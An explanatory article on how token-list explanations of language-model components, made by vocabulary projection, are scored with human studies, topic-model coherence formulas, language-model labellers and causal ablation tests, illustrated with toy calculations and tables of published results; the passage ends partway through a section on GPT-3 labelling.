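# Scoring token-list explanations of language model components: coherence metrics, automated labels and causal tests

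## What is a token-list explanation, and what does it claim?

A token-list explanation describes one part of a language model by the words which that part makes the model more, or less, likely to produce. If "coffee", "tea" and "soda" are at the top of the list for a unit inside the network, a researcher may label the unit "promotes drinks". Such lists are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its output. They are popular because producing one takes only a single matrix multiplication, without running the model on any text. Researchers can easily read more into a list than the multiplication supports, so they have looked for ways to score lists instead of judging them by eye. A score should measure different things depending on how a reader interprets the list.

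### The parts of the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 50,257 of them. Given some text, the model computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

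The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector by rescaling it, then multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row per token. Each token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector.

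Here, a component is any part of the model that adds a vector to the stream. Each layer has a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each neuron has a reading vector, which determines how strongly it fires on the current stream, and a fixed writing vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. An attention head gathers information from earlier positions in the text and adds a transformed mixture of it to the current position. This output varies from text to text, so a token list made from it applies only to one position in one text.

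A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of active units. These units, called features, are not part of the model as its developers trained it. Each unit has a direction in activation space, which researchers treat much like a neuron's writing vector. Autoencoders usually have 16 to 128 times as many units as the model has dimensions, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

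### From a vector to a list

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist noticed that the unembedding gives sensible-looking tokens even when applied to the residual stream halfway through GPT-2, and named this the logit lens in the post *interpreting GPT*. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues applied the same matrix to the writing vectors of single MLP neurons. Others have since done the same for attention heads and SAE features.

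The operation, often called vocabulary projection, is short enough to write in one line. For a component with output vector v,

token scores = W_U · norm(v),

where norm is the model's final normalisation. One sorts the scores and keeps the k highest as the tokens the component promotes, and often the k lowest as the tokens it suppresses. The choice of k is a matter of convention. Geva and colleagues showed their human readers 30 tokens per neuron, while Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, passed 50 from each end to a language model that wrote the label.

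As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose the stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has five tokens and a component has v = (2, 1). The last column gives the next-token probabilities if all five tokens started at 20% and the component then fired with an activation of 1.

| Token | Unembedding row | Score | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | 4 | 49% |
| puppy | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 30% |
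| cat | (1, 1) | 3 | 18% |
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.5% |
| tax | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.1% |

A reader would label the top three tokens "pets". The token "the" has a positive score and its logit goes up, but its probability falls from 20% to 2.5% because the other logits go up by more. One partial fix is to subtract the average score, here 1.9, from each entry, which leaves "the" at −0.9.

The scores in the table also apply only to an activation of 1. Geva and colleagues split a neuron's effect on a token into a static score, which depends only on the weights, and a coefficient that depends on the input. An activation of 2 doubles every score in the table. An activation of −1 reverses the signs, so "tax" becomes the token that gains.

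The toy example leaves out normalisation. This is harmless for this one vector, because dividing by its size would shrink all five scores by the same factor. In a running model, however, the divisor depends on the whole stream, including what every other component has added. The usual shortcut is to freeze the divisor at the value it had during the run. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this introduces. For each attention head in the smallest GPT-2, they compared the frozen estimate with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and normalised again. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true change. In a version of the model they had retrained to work without normalisation, the error was zero. So the frozen readout is a rough guide to how much a component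 adds on a given input, even when its effects through later components are left out.

### Four claims in one list

Someone who looks at "dog, puppy, cat" and writes "pets" beside the component has made up to four claims, perhaps without noticing.

| Claim | In the toy example | What a score has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | dog, puppy and cat belong together | how closely the listed tokens relate to one another |
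| Label | "pets" captures what they share | whether the label fits the listed tokens and excludes others |
| Direct promotion | the component's own write raises these tokens | the direct effect on the logits |
| Behaviour | altering the component changes the model's output accordingly | the total effect on the output |

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define two terms from causal analysis, direct effect and total effect, for language models. To measure a component's direct effect, researchers change its output, hold all later components at their values from the original run, and record how the logits change. To measure its total effect, they make the same change but let everything downstream recompute. McGrath and colleagues freeze the final normalisation when they compute a direct effect, whereas Baroni and colleagues let it respond to the change.

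The change is usually an ablation or an amplification. Ablation removes the component's contribution during a run by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Amplification (also called steering or clamping) holds the component's activation above its natural level. In both cases the rest of the model normally runs as usual, so both methods measure total effects.

Surveys tend to classify vocabulary projection as a correlational method. Zhang and colleagues do so, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, warn against drawing causal conclusions from it. This warning is right about behaviour but slightly understates what the method shows about direct promotion. McGrath and colleagues show algebraically that, with the normalisation frozen, unembedding a component's actual output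 gives exactly the direct effect that setting that output to zero would remove. If the activation is known, the projection therefore nearly establishes direct promotion, but it does not show how later layers will respond.

### How the claims come apart

A list can have a clear theme and still get a poor label. In the toy example, "dogs" would leave out "cat", and "animals" would lead a reader to expect "horse". Rai and colleagues give the example of pancakes, coffee and bread, which suggest the label "breakfast". That label also predicts "cereal" and "eggs", but someone has to check whether those tokens score highly. Real lists are messier. Geva and colleagues show a GPT-2 neuron whose top tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". These tokens are plainly related, but the label "drinks" leaves out "sushi", and "food and drink" does not quite account for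 "bar".

Many neurons also mix several unrelated concepts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) treat this as normal. They split each neuron's vector into several directions, each with its own token list, before describing it. A short label for the whole neuron may accurately describe one of those directions and omit the rest.

Even when the label is good, the component may not raise the tokens it covers. Recent models such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two separate readings of the stream and can be negative. A gated neuron with the toy's writing vector would therefore lower "dog" on some inputs, even though its list would still be labelled "pets". Other components rarely activate. Some SAE features have no known input that activates them, but one can still produce a tidy token list for each.

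A token list also doesn't show which inputs make the component fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that promotes tokens about war but activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. It seems to complete phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". An activation-based description, written from the inputs that make the feature fire, would mention business, while an output-based description, written from the tokens it promotes, would mention war. A reader who had only the output-based description would look for the feature in the wrong texts.

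The best-studied of these gaps occurs when a component directly promotes a token without a matching change in the model's behaviour. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time while it completed factual statements. When they removed an attention layer that had been raising the right answer's logit, a later attention layer often raised it more than before, and later MLP layers that had been lowering it did so less. In the middle of the network, these two responses, known as self-repair, together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If the same share were restored in the toy example, removing the component would directly lower the logit of "dog" by 4, but the logit would end up only 1.2 lower. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines the amount of repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct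 effect, which here is −1.2 − (−4) = 2.8.

A small total effect is thus poor evidence against direct promotion. The toy component did add 4 to "dog" in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues more generally that ablation can understate how much a component matters and misattribute what it did, because later components adjust.

A component with no meaningful token list can also change the output a good deal. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models. These neurons write large vectors, but almost entirely in directions to which the unembedding gives almost no weight, so their scores are nearly the same for every token. They affect the output through the final normalisation. When they make the residual stream larger, the normalisation divides it by a larger number,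 which shrinks the gaps between the logits.

The toy example can show this with a third dimension in which every unembedding row has a zero. A component that writes (0, 0, 5) then has token scores of 0. But if the stream holds (2, 1, 0), adding the component's output raises the divisor (the root mean square of the entries) from 1.29 to 3.16, which shrinks the gap between "dog" and "tax" from 4.6 to 1.9. The model becomes less confident, but its top token stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues compared six of these entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer. The random neurons' effect on the model's loss was about the same whether or not the divisor was frozen, while freezing it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

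### Why depth matters

Except for entropy neurons, token lists are easiest to interpret in the last layer. After a neuron in the final MLP writes to the residual stream, only the normalisation and the unembedding remain, so no later layer can repair, erase or reuse its output. The neuron's direct and total effects are therefore nearly the same, and a single projection can describe both.

When a component is in an earlier layer, every later layer can read its output, and attention heads can carry that output to other positions in the text, where the component has no direct effect. In McGrath and colleagues' ablations, very late layers had hardly any effect beyond the direct one, while early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

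The toy example shows how misleading a list can be in that situation. Suppose an early component writes (−1, 1.5). Its scores are −2 for "dog", −0.75 for "puppy", 0.5 for "cat", 1.5 for "the" and 1 for "tax", so its top three are "the", "tax" and "cat", which looks like noise. Suppose also that a later neuron fires on exactly this direction and writes (4, 2). Together, the two writes add 6.5 to "cat", 6.25 to "puppy" and 6 to "dog", so the early component promotes pets by way of the later neuron. Its list correctly described its direct effect, but that effect was a minor part of what it did.

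*interpreting GPT* offers an explanation for why the unembedding can make sense of vectors from before the last layer. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use from layer to layer, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one. Neither guarantees a readable result, since a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly the same predictions, and give gibberish under the lens. The post also describes a case where information is present but does not show in the readout. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the token ranks low in the readout until the very last layers.

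The layer at which the coordinates begin to match differs between models. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers 18 and 22 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B as the best aligned with the unembedding. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the logit lens works reasonably well in late layers and worse in earlier ones. The logit lens assumes that later layers leave a direction unchanged. The paper proposes a corrected readout, the Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect of those layers instead. The two lenses agree closely over the last several layers, but in roughly the first third of the network the Jacobian lens is also mostly noise.

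## Can the coherence of a token list be measured?

The theme is the easiest to check of the four claims that a token list can carry, because the check uses only the tokens and doesn't require running the model. Scores for the theme are called coherence scores, and most of them come from topic modelling, an older technique that sorts documents into themes and presents each theme as a list of its most probable words. Topic modellers have tried for more than fifteen years to replace human judgments of coherence with a formula, with mixed success, and token lists add further problems.

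### Human readers

Geva and colleagues ran the study that comes closest to a human benchmark for token lists. They sampled ten neurons per layer from the 12-layer GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of whole words. This gave 120 and 160 lists of 30 tokens each. Graduate students in natural language processing looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens in a list. They described each pattern and classed it as semantic (such as mammals), syntactic (such as past-tense verbs) or, in WikiLM only, as names. For comparison, the study included ten random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

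| | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens that fit a pattern, real neurons | 55.1% | 37% |
| Top tokens that fit a pattern, random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Patterns per real neuron | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Patterns per random vector | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

These are percentages of tokens, not neurons. A typical GPT-2 list had about 11 tokens that fitted some pattern and 19 that fitted none. The random vectors scored higher than one might expect, but their score depends heavily on which kinds of pattern are counted. In WikiLM the students found no semantic or syntactic pattern in any random list, so the 22.7% consisted entirely of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2 they marked 24.9% of the real neurons' tokens as semantic, against 4% for random vectors. A score that counts only shared meaning would therefore be about six times as high for real neurons as for random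 vectors, while a score that counts any pattern would be little more than twice as high.

This measure is somewhat subjective. Geva and colleagues do not report how often two annotators agreed, and a generous annotator can apply a pattern to loosely related words. In their worked example, the annotator put 24 of the 30 words under "positions/directions", including "Then", "lead" and "Past", and marked three words as a second pattern, "naming", although the rules asked for at least four. Geva and colleagues think the shares are too low if anything, because annotators saw the tokens without context and some patterns need specialist knowledge. That is plausible for the real neurons, but context and specialist knowledge might also have helped annotators find more patterns in the random lists.

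Annotation is also slow. One list took 8.5 minutes on average, so the 280 lists took about 40 hours. At that rate, a single annotator would need about 5,200 hours for all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small.

### Spotting the intruder

Asking people to find a pattern invites them to find one. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, replaced that question with one that has a right answer. Their word intrusion task shows a reader six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of a topic, and the sixth is an intruder that has a low probability in that topic but a high one in some other topic. The second condition stops readers from picking the intruder just because it is rare. The score for a topic is

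precision = (readers who pick the intruder) / (all readers),

and guessing gives 1/6, or about 0.17. Most people pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. With an incoherent list they choose more or less at random. They may also agree on the wrong word: in one topic of mostly political words, seven of the eight readers picked "taxis", which belonged to the topic as the model had learned it.

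Chang and colleagues gave crowdworkers the task with topics from three kinds of topic model. The models that predicted unseen documents better tended to have topics with lower precision. So a measure of how well a model fits its data can't replace a measure of whether people understand its parts.

A researcher could run the same task on a neuron, using its five top tokens and one token that scores low on it but high on another neuron. The reader wouldn't have to name the theme, and the chance of guessing correctly is known to be one in six. The task would need some changes, though. Chang and colleagues told their readers to go by meaning and ignore grammar and spelling, so a neuron that promotes adverbs or capitalised words would fail. Five tokens are also a small part of a list of 30, and the task is trivial if those five are variants of one word, such as "thank", "Thank" and "THANK".

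The difficulty also depends on the intruder. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, ran word intrusion on topics from philosophy of science journals, with philosophy students as readers. Readers missed the intruder more often when it was closer in meaning to the topic's own words. The correlation was weak (−0.145), but the intruders were closer for some topic models than for others, which made the test harder for those models. Adjusting for this changed the scores slightly but didn't change the models' ranking.

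### Counting words that appear together

Topic modellers wanted a formula that would predict what readers say. The standard one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(a, b) = log[ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] / −log P(a, b).

Here P(a) is the share of text windows, often ten words long, that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. NPMI is 1 if the words always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. Suppose "dog" occurs in 1% of windows, "puppy" in 0.1% and both in 0.05%. If the words were independent, both would occur in 0.001% of windows. They occur together 50 times as often as that, so their NPMI is 3.91 / 7.60 = 0.51. The coherence of a list is the average NPMI over all its pairs. A popular variant, C_v, gives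 each word a vector of its NPMI values with the other listed words and measures how well these vectors align.

Early studies found that NPMI correlated with human judgements, and researchers then largely stopped collecting those judgements. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, checked forty papers that proposed neural topic models and found no systematic human evaluation in any of them. They then ran their own human evaluation of one classical and two neural models, with at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI and also did best at word intrusion, but when crowdworkers rated how related the words were, the classical model scored highest.

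For individual topics, the correlations between the formulas' scores and the readers' scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task, the formula and the text used for counting. Hoyle and colleagues also tested how well the formulas identify the better of two models. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and looked at the cases where a formula's scores for the two sets differed significantly. Readers' scores showed no meaningful difference in about a fifth of these cases for the best formula, and in 31% to 48% for NPMI.

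NPMI sometimes disagreed with readers' judgments. A topic of abbreviations from company earnings tables ("6mo", "qtr", "9mo") had a very high NPMI of 0.56, because these strings constantly appear side by side, but readers rated it 1.6 out of 3. A topic with "Medicaid", "hospitals" and "uninsured" had an NPMI of only 0.13, although 96% of readers found the intruder. Readers can also miss a real theme, as they did with a list containing "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", which came from newspaper property listings.

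In a more recent study, Prouteau and colleagues compared six topic models. One of them, Top2Vec, chooses a topic's words by taking those whose vectors have the highest cosine with a central vector, which is nearly how vocabulary projection produces a token list. Top2Vec had the highest C_v of the six (0.72 to 0.80) but the lowest intrusion accuracy (69%). BERTopic, which picks words by how distinctive they are of a group of documents, had the second-lowest C_v and the highest accuracy (90%). The confidence intervals were wide and the texts specialised, so this result is suggestive but doesn't establish a general rule about lists drawn from a vector.

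*When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) finds that, for topics whose vocabulary shifts over time, the correlation between traditional coherence scores and human ratings differs widely by model and dataset.

Co-occurrence counts have another drawback for token lists. A topic groups words that appear in the same document, whereas a component that acts on the next token often promotes alternatives for a single slot. One GPT-2 neuron in Geva and colleagues' sample promotes "which", "whose", "whom" and "where", and another promotes "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". A writer usually chooses only one word from such a list, so a ten-word window will seldom contain several. NPMI could easily give the list a low score even though most readers would see the pattern at once.

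### Language models as raters

Many topic modellers have responded to these results by giving the readers' tasks to a language model. *S2WTM* (2025) uses a protocol that Stammbach and colleagues proposed in 2023. GPT-4 rates each list from 1 ("not very related") to 3 ("very related"). In a separate task, it looks for an intruder word that has been inserted.

*Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) omits the inserted word. A chatbot receives the list, gives a one-word topic and names every word that doesn't fit. The score is 1 − (words named / words listed), averaged over all topics. If a chatbot called the toy vocabulary "pets" and rejected "the" and "tax", the list of five would score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. This version loses the main advantage of word intrusion, a known right answer, so a lenient chatbot will find most lists coherent.

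The evidence on whether such raters match people is mixed. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) tested the rating protocol with GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a topic about parsing 2.8 and 3 out of 3 under two versions of the prompt, although human users agreed relatively poorly about that topic. In *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which builds topics out of SAE features, GPT-4.1 was given a document and chose which of two models had described it better. Its rankings agreed strongly with human ones, but the document supplies context that a bare token list lacks, so the agreement may not carry over to token lists.

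*Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compares the formulas with language-model raters on three collections of text. The table gives the formulas' rank correlations with the language models' coherence ratings, each computed over 90 topic models.

| Formula | LASER | LEGAL | SPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_v | 0.47 | −0.18 | 0.14 |
| NPMI | 0.55 | −0.34 | 0.23 |
| UMass | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

In the LEGAL collection, topic models with higher NPMI got lower ratings from language models. UMass, an older formula that counts how often words share a document, agreed with the ratings in all three collections. Yet Hoyle and colleagues had found that UMass correlated poorly with human judgement. One study compares whole topic models and the other single topics, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a formula that agrees with a language model may still disagree with people. The language models'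 ratings and their results on the intrusion task correlated at 0.51 to 0.68, so even these two measures of coherence are only loosely interchangeable.

### Cosines between embeddings

A cheaper approach uses embeddings, the vectors that represent words or tokens inside a model. The cosine of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For a list of k tokens with embeddings e₁ to e_k,

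coherence = average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

In the toy vocabulary from the previous section, the cosines are 0.95 for "dog" and "puppy", 0.71 for "dog" and "cat", and 0.89 for "puppy" and "cat", with a mean of 0.85. The mean over all ten pairs in the five-token vocabulary is only 0.09, so the list appears far more coherent than the vocabulary as a whole.

*Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) cites earlier work in which embedding-based coherence matched human judgement better than co-occurrence counts did, and Prouteau and colleagues recommend developing it further. The two approaches overlap, however, because several common kinds of word embedding amount to compressed tables of pointwise mutual information, as Hoyle and colleagues point out. *Reading Tea Leaves* tested pairwise similarity directly, though it took its similarities from a dictionary-like database instead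 of embeddings. The average similarity of the listed words had a correlation of only 0.11 with how often readers found the intruder. The number of senses the words had was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.24.

Very few published studies apply this score to the token lists of transformer components. The closest work, Foote's *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024), scores the inputs that make a neuron fire. Foote multiplies the vector that reaches a GPT-2 neuron by the neuron's reading weights, entry by entry, to keep only the information the neuron responds to. Inputs that activate the neuron for the same reason then lie close together, and the average distance between inputs indicates how many unrelated things the neuron responds to. Across all of GPT-2's neurons, the median distance within a cluster of inputs was 0.21 with the weights and 0.31 without them,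 and the weights also moved clusters further apart. This method measures the coherence of the inputs that activate a neuron, which can be high even when the neuron's token list is incoherent.

The score depends on an arbitrary choice of origin, which is one reason to treat it with caution. Adding the vector (3, 3) to every unembedding row in the toy model changes every logit by the same amount, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the mean cosine of "dog, puppy, cat" rises from 0.85 to 0.99, and the mean over all ten pairs in the vocabulary rises from 0.09 to 0.97. Subtracting the average row from each row before taking cosines removes this dependence. The mean is then 0.54 for the list and −0.20 for all ten pairs, whatever vector was added to the rows.

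### Why the score can be circular

Even after centring, a coherence score that uses the unembedding rows partly measures how the list was made. Tokens are listed because their unembedding rows point in roughly the same direction as the component's output vector, and rows that align with one vector tend to align with each other.

The toy model is small enough to work this out in full. Let the component's vector point in any direction, with all directions equally likely, and take the top three tokens each time:

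| Share of directions | Top three tokens | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | dog, puppy, cat | 0.85 |
| 11% | puppy, cat, the | 0.64 |
| 34% | cat, the, tax | 0.00 |
| 7% | dog, the, tax | −0.33 |
| 13% | dog, puppy, tax | −0.33 |

The average score is 0.30, more than three times the 0.09 expected for three tokens chosen at random. Over a third of random directions give the full "pets" list, which scores 0.85, so a component that had learned nothing about animals could score as well as one that had.

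Two separate effects contribute to this in a real model, and the simpler one is small. If two tokens each have a cosine of c with the component's vector and otherwise have nothing in common, their cosine with each other averages c². If the rows pointed in random directions in the 768 dimensions of the small GPT-2, a random vector would have cosines of only about 0.13 with its top 30 tokens, so the average cosine between tokens on the list would be less than 0.02.

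The larger effect arises because the rows don't point in random directions. Tokens with similar rows get similar scores from every vector, whatever the vector represents, so they tend to appear in the same lists. As Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) note in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a common word often has four tokens, with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space. A random vector that scores one of these tokens highly will probably score others highly too. The resulting increase in coherence depends on how tightly a model's rows cluster, so one has to measure it for each model by scoring the lists of random vectors.

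One way to avoid this problem is to score the list with embeddings from a different model. Prouteau and colleagues did something similar when they used a general-purpose text embedding to measure how close each intruder was to its topic. Most of the topics had been made without that embedding. Tokens with similar rows would still appear together in lists, but a list would no longer score higher for agreeing with the matrix that produced it.

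Word fragments make coherence harder to measure. One GPT-2 neuron in Geva and colleagues' paper promotes "transparency", "disclosure", "humility" and "accountability", but also "parency" and "iquette". A reader can guess that these are the ends of "transparency" and "etiquette". An embedding trained on whole words has no entry for them, and one with a different vocabulary will split them into other pieces and may produce a vector that means little. Dropping the fragments would make the neuron look more coherent than it is, and completing them means guessing what the model would have written before them.

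An outside embedding may also miss themes that matter inside a language model. Some neurons promote tokens that begin with a space, or suppress those that contain an opening bracket. These sets are well defined, but their members share no meaning, so an embedding trained to capture meaning could give them a low coherence score. Such a score is therefore weak evidence that a component has no theme.

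### Using all the scores

Everything so far concerns the top of the list. The projection gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, though, and Gurnee and colleagues use the shape of that whole distribution. If s is a token's score, μ the mean of all scores and σ their standard deviation, then

- variance is the average of (s − μ)²
- skew is the average of ((s − μ)/σ)³
- kurtosis is the average of ((s − μ)/σ)⁴.

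Skew is positive when the extreme scores are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low. Kurtosis is large when a few tokens lie very far from the rest. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Gurnee and colleagues use these numbers to pick out three types of neuron. The invented examples below illustrate each type with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

| Neuron | Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
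|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | ten tokens at +4, the rest at 0 | 0.16 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | ten tokens at −4, the rest at 0 | 0.16 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | half at +1, half at −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Examples from the 24-layer GPT-2 include a prediction neuron for the numbers 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and a partition neuron that raises tokens with a leading space and lowers those without. Gurnee and colleagues computed the statistics for every neuron in five copies of this model, each trained from a different random start. Prediction neurons became steadily more common after the network's halfway point, but at the very end suppression neurons abruptly became the more common type. The pattern was almost identical in all five copies and largely the same in five models from the Pythia family. This supports the view that neurons in late layers have organised effects on the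 vocabulary, and it corrects the emphasis of Geva and colleagues, who had described these layers mainly as promoting tokens.

The suppression neurons also show that the shape reveals little about when a neuron acts. They fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that such a neuron moderates a prediction other neurons have already made, so a neuron that lowers the probability of year tokens would be active mostly where a year is likely.

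These statistics are quick to compute and need no embeddings, human readers or word counts. But they don't depend on which tokens have the high scores. If someone shuffled the vocabulary so that the prediction neuron's ten tokens became "kg", "Viking", "sushi" and seven other unrelated words, its kurtosis would still be 98. High kurtosis shows that a component singles out a few tokens, but not that those tokens are related.

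To close that gap, Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automatic tests, each based on a property such as "contains a digit" or "is all capitals". A test splits the vocabulary into tokens with the property and tokens without it, and asks how much of the variance the split accounts for:

variance explained = 1 − (average variance within the two groups) / (total variance),

where the average weights each group by its size. In the toy example the scores are 4, 3.5, 3, 1 and −2, with a variance of 4.84. Splitting them into pets and non-pets leaves an average variance of 1.0 within the groups, so "pets" explains 79%. However, "the" and "tax" are also the only two tokens that begin with t. The property "begins with t" makes the same split and explains the same 79%. A larger vocabulary would tell the two apart, but overlapping properties remain a problem at any size.

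### Token set enrichment

Token set enrichment analysis uses the same idea but considers only the order of the tokens. Interpretability researchers adapted it from genetics, where biologists use it to test whether a known group of genes tends to be unusually active in, for example, a tumour. The method takes a set of tokens, such as all verbs ending in "-ing", and goes through the component's full ranking from the highest score to the lowest. A running total goes up at every token in the set and down at every other token, with steps sized so that it ends at zero. The enrichment score is the total's furthest distance from zero.

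For the toy component, the pets take the first three places, so the total climbs by a third each time and reaches 1, the maximum. For the set "dog, the", the total goes 0.5, 0.17, −0.17, 0.33, 0, so the score is 0.5. A score is more impressive the less likely it is to occur by chance. There are ten ways to choose three tokens from five, so a random set of three would match the pets' perfect score one time in ten.

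The method has more tokens to use in a real vocabulary, and it can correct a label based only on the top tokens. One SAE feature in GPT-2 small has a token list of two-letter, all-capital tokens that start with a space. Its enrichment score is high for the set of all 2,775 all-capital tokens. The full distribution shows that the feature raises such tokens quite generally, so a label based on the list alone would be too narrow.

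Someone has to supply the sets, so the test can't find a theme that nobody thought of. Its results also depend on the quality of the sets. An automatic part-of-speech tagger, for example, put "Viking", "Ring" and "String" among the "-ing" verbs. Past-tense verbs and past participles share so many forms that a feature which promotes one set will usually score highly on the other. The number of tests also grows quickly. Checking 5,000 features against five sets takes 25,000 tests, and about 1,250 of them would pass a 5% threshold even if no feature were related to any set.

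Calculating the odds by shuffling tokens, as in the toy example, also makes the results look stronger than they are. Shuffling treats token ranks as independent, but tokens with similar unembedding rows move up and down the ranking together. If a set consists of such tokens, many random vectors will rank most of it at the top or the bottom. A fairer comparison would keep the set fixed and measure how often a random vector enriches it as much as the component does.

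## How well do language models turn token lists into labels?

Unlike token set enrichment, a language model can suggest themes that nobody has supplied, and it is fast enough to label every component in a network. It can also suggest a theme when the tokens have none, so its labels need separate tests. But the most common tests check when a component fires, which a token list doesn't describe.

### From list to label

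To label a component, a program inserts the component's top tokens, and often its bottom ones, into a prompt that asks a language model (the labeller) what they have in common. The prompt usually includes a few solved examples, and a well-designed one allows the answer "no pattern". The labeller replies with a phrase such as "drinks", which the program stores as the component's output-based description.

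The number of tokens in the list matters, and a fixed number, such as Gur-Arieh and colleagues' 50 from each end, doesn't reflect how many tokens a component singles out. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a cut-off. It studies transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that approximate a whole MLP layer. In GPT-2, it keeps only the tokens whose scores lie more than 4 standard deviations from the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three tokens would pass by chance, so a feature with no real preferences would get almost no list.

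Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't use a labeller. Their method merges forms such as "dog" and "dogs" and presents the remaining tokens as the description. This rules out invented themes, but readers have to find the real ones themselves. The researchers run the model on tokens that should make the feature fire and discard any that don't. They have no such check for the tokens a feature promotes, and they warn that these may be noisy.

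### GPT-3 and the singular vectors

In 2022 Millidge and Black, of the AI company Conjecture, had GPT-3 label directions taken from GPT-2's weight matrices. They thought most single neurons too mixed to describe, so they split each matrix with a singular value decomposition:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term in the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix reads its input along the direction v, scales it by the singular value s, and writes the result along u. One of these two vectors lies in the residual stream, so projecting it onto the vocabulary gives a token list. For an MLP's output matrix, that vector is u, and the list shows what the layer promotes. For the input matrix, it is v, and the list shows what the layer responds to.

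The prompt presented the task as a verbal aptitude test, with six solved examples of fifteen tokens each. In four of them, the answer was that the words had no shared meaning. A second prompt showed GPT-3 a list with its proposed theme and asked whether the theme was right. A direction counted as interpretable only if it passed both steps. About 70–80% of the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2 passed. The share tended to rise with depth, often from 40–50% to 80–90%.

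Millidge and Black had no correct answers to compare these labels with, so they mostly relied on spot checks. They had also judged 960 directions from the 24-layer GPT-2 by hand, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme. Later layers were easier to interpret by both methods, but the results differed for the directions with the largest singular values, a difference Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency. The first direction in a layer usually failed the hand check but passed the GPT-3 check about as often as the others.

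The prompt may explain part of it. The first direction typically lists very frequent tokens, such as "the" and "and". The prompt's first solved example was such a list, with the answer "most of these words are prepositions", although only five of the fifteen tokens are. Another example contained "total", "olute", "complete", "all" and "unconditional", and the answer was that they had no shared meaning, though many readers would see a theme of completeness.

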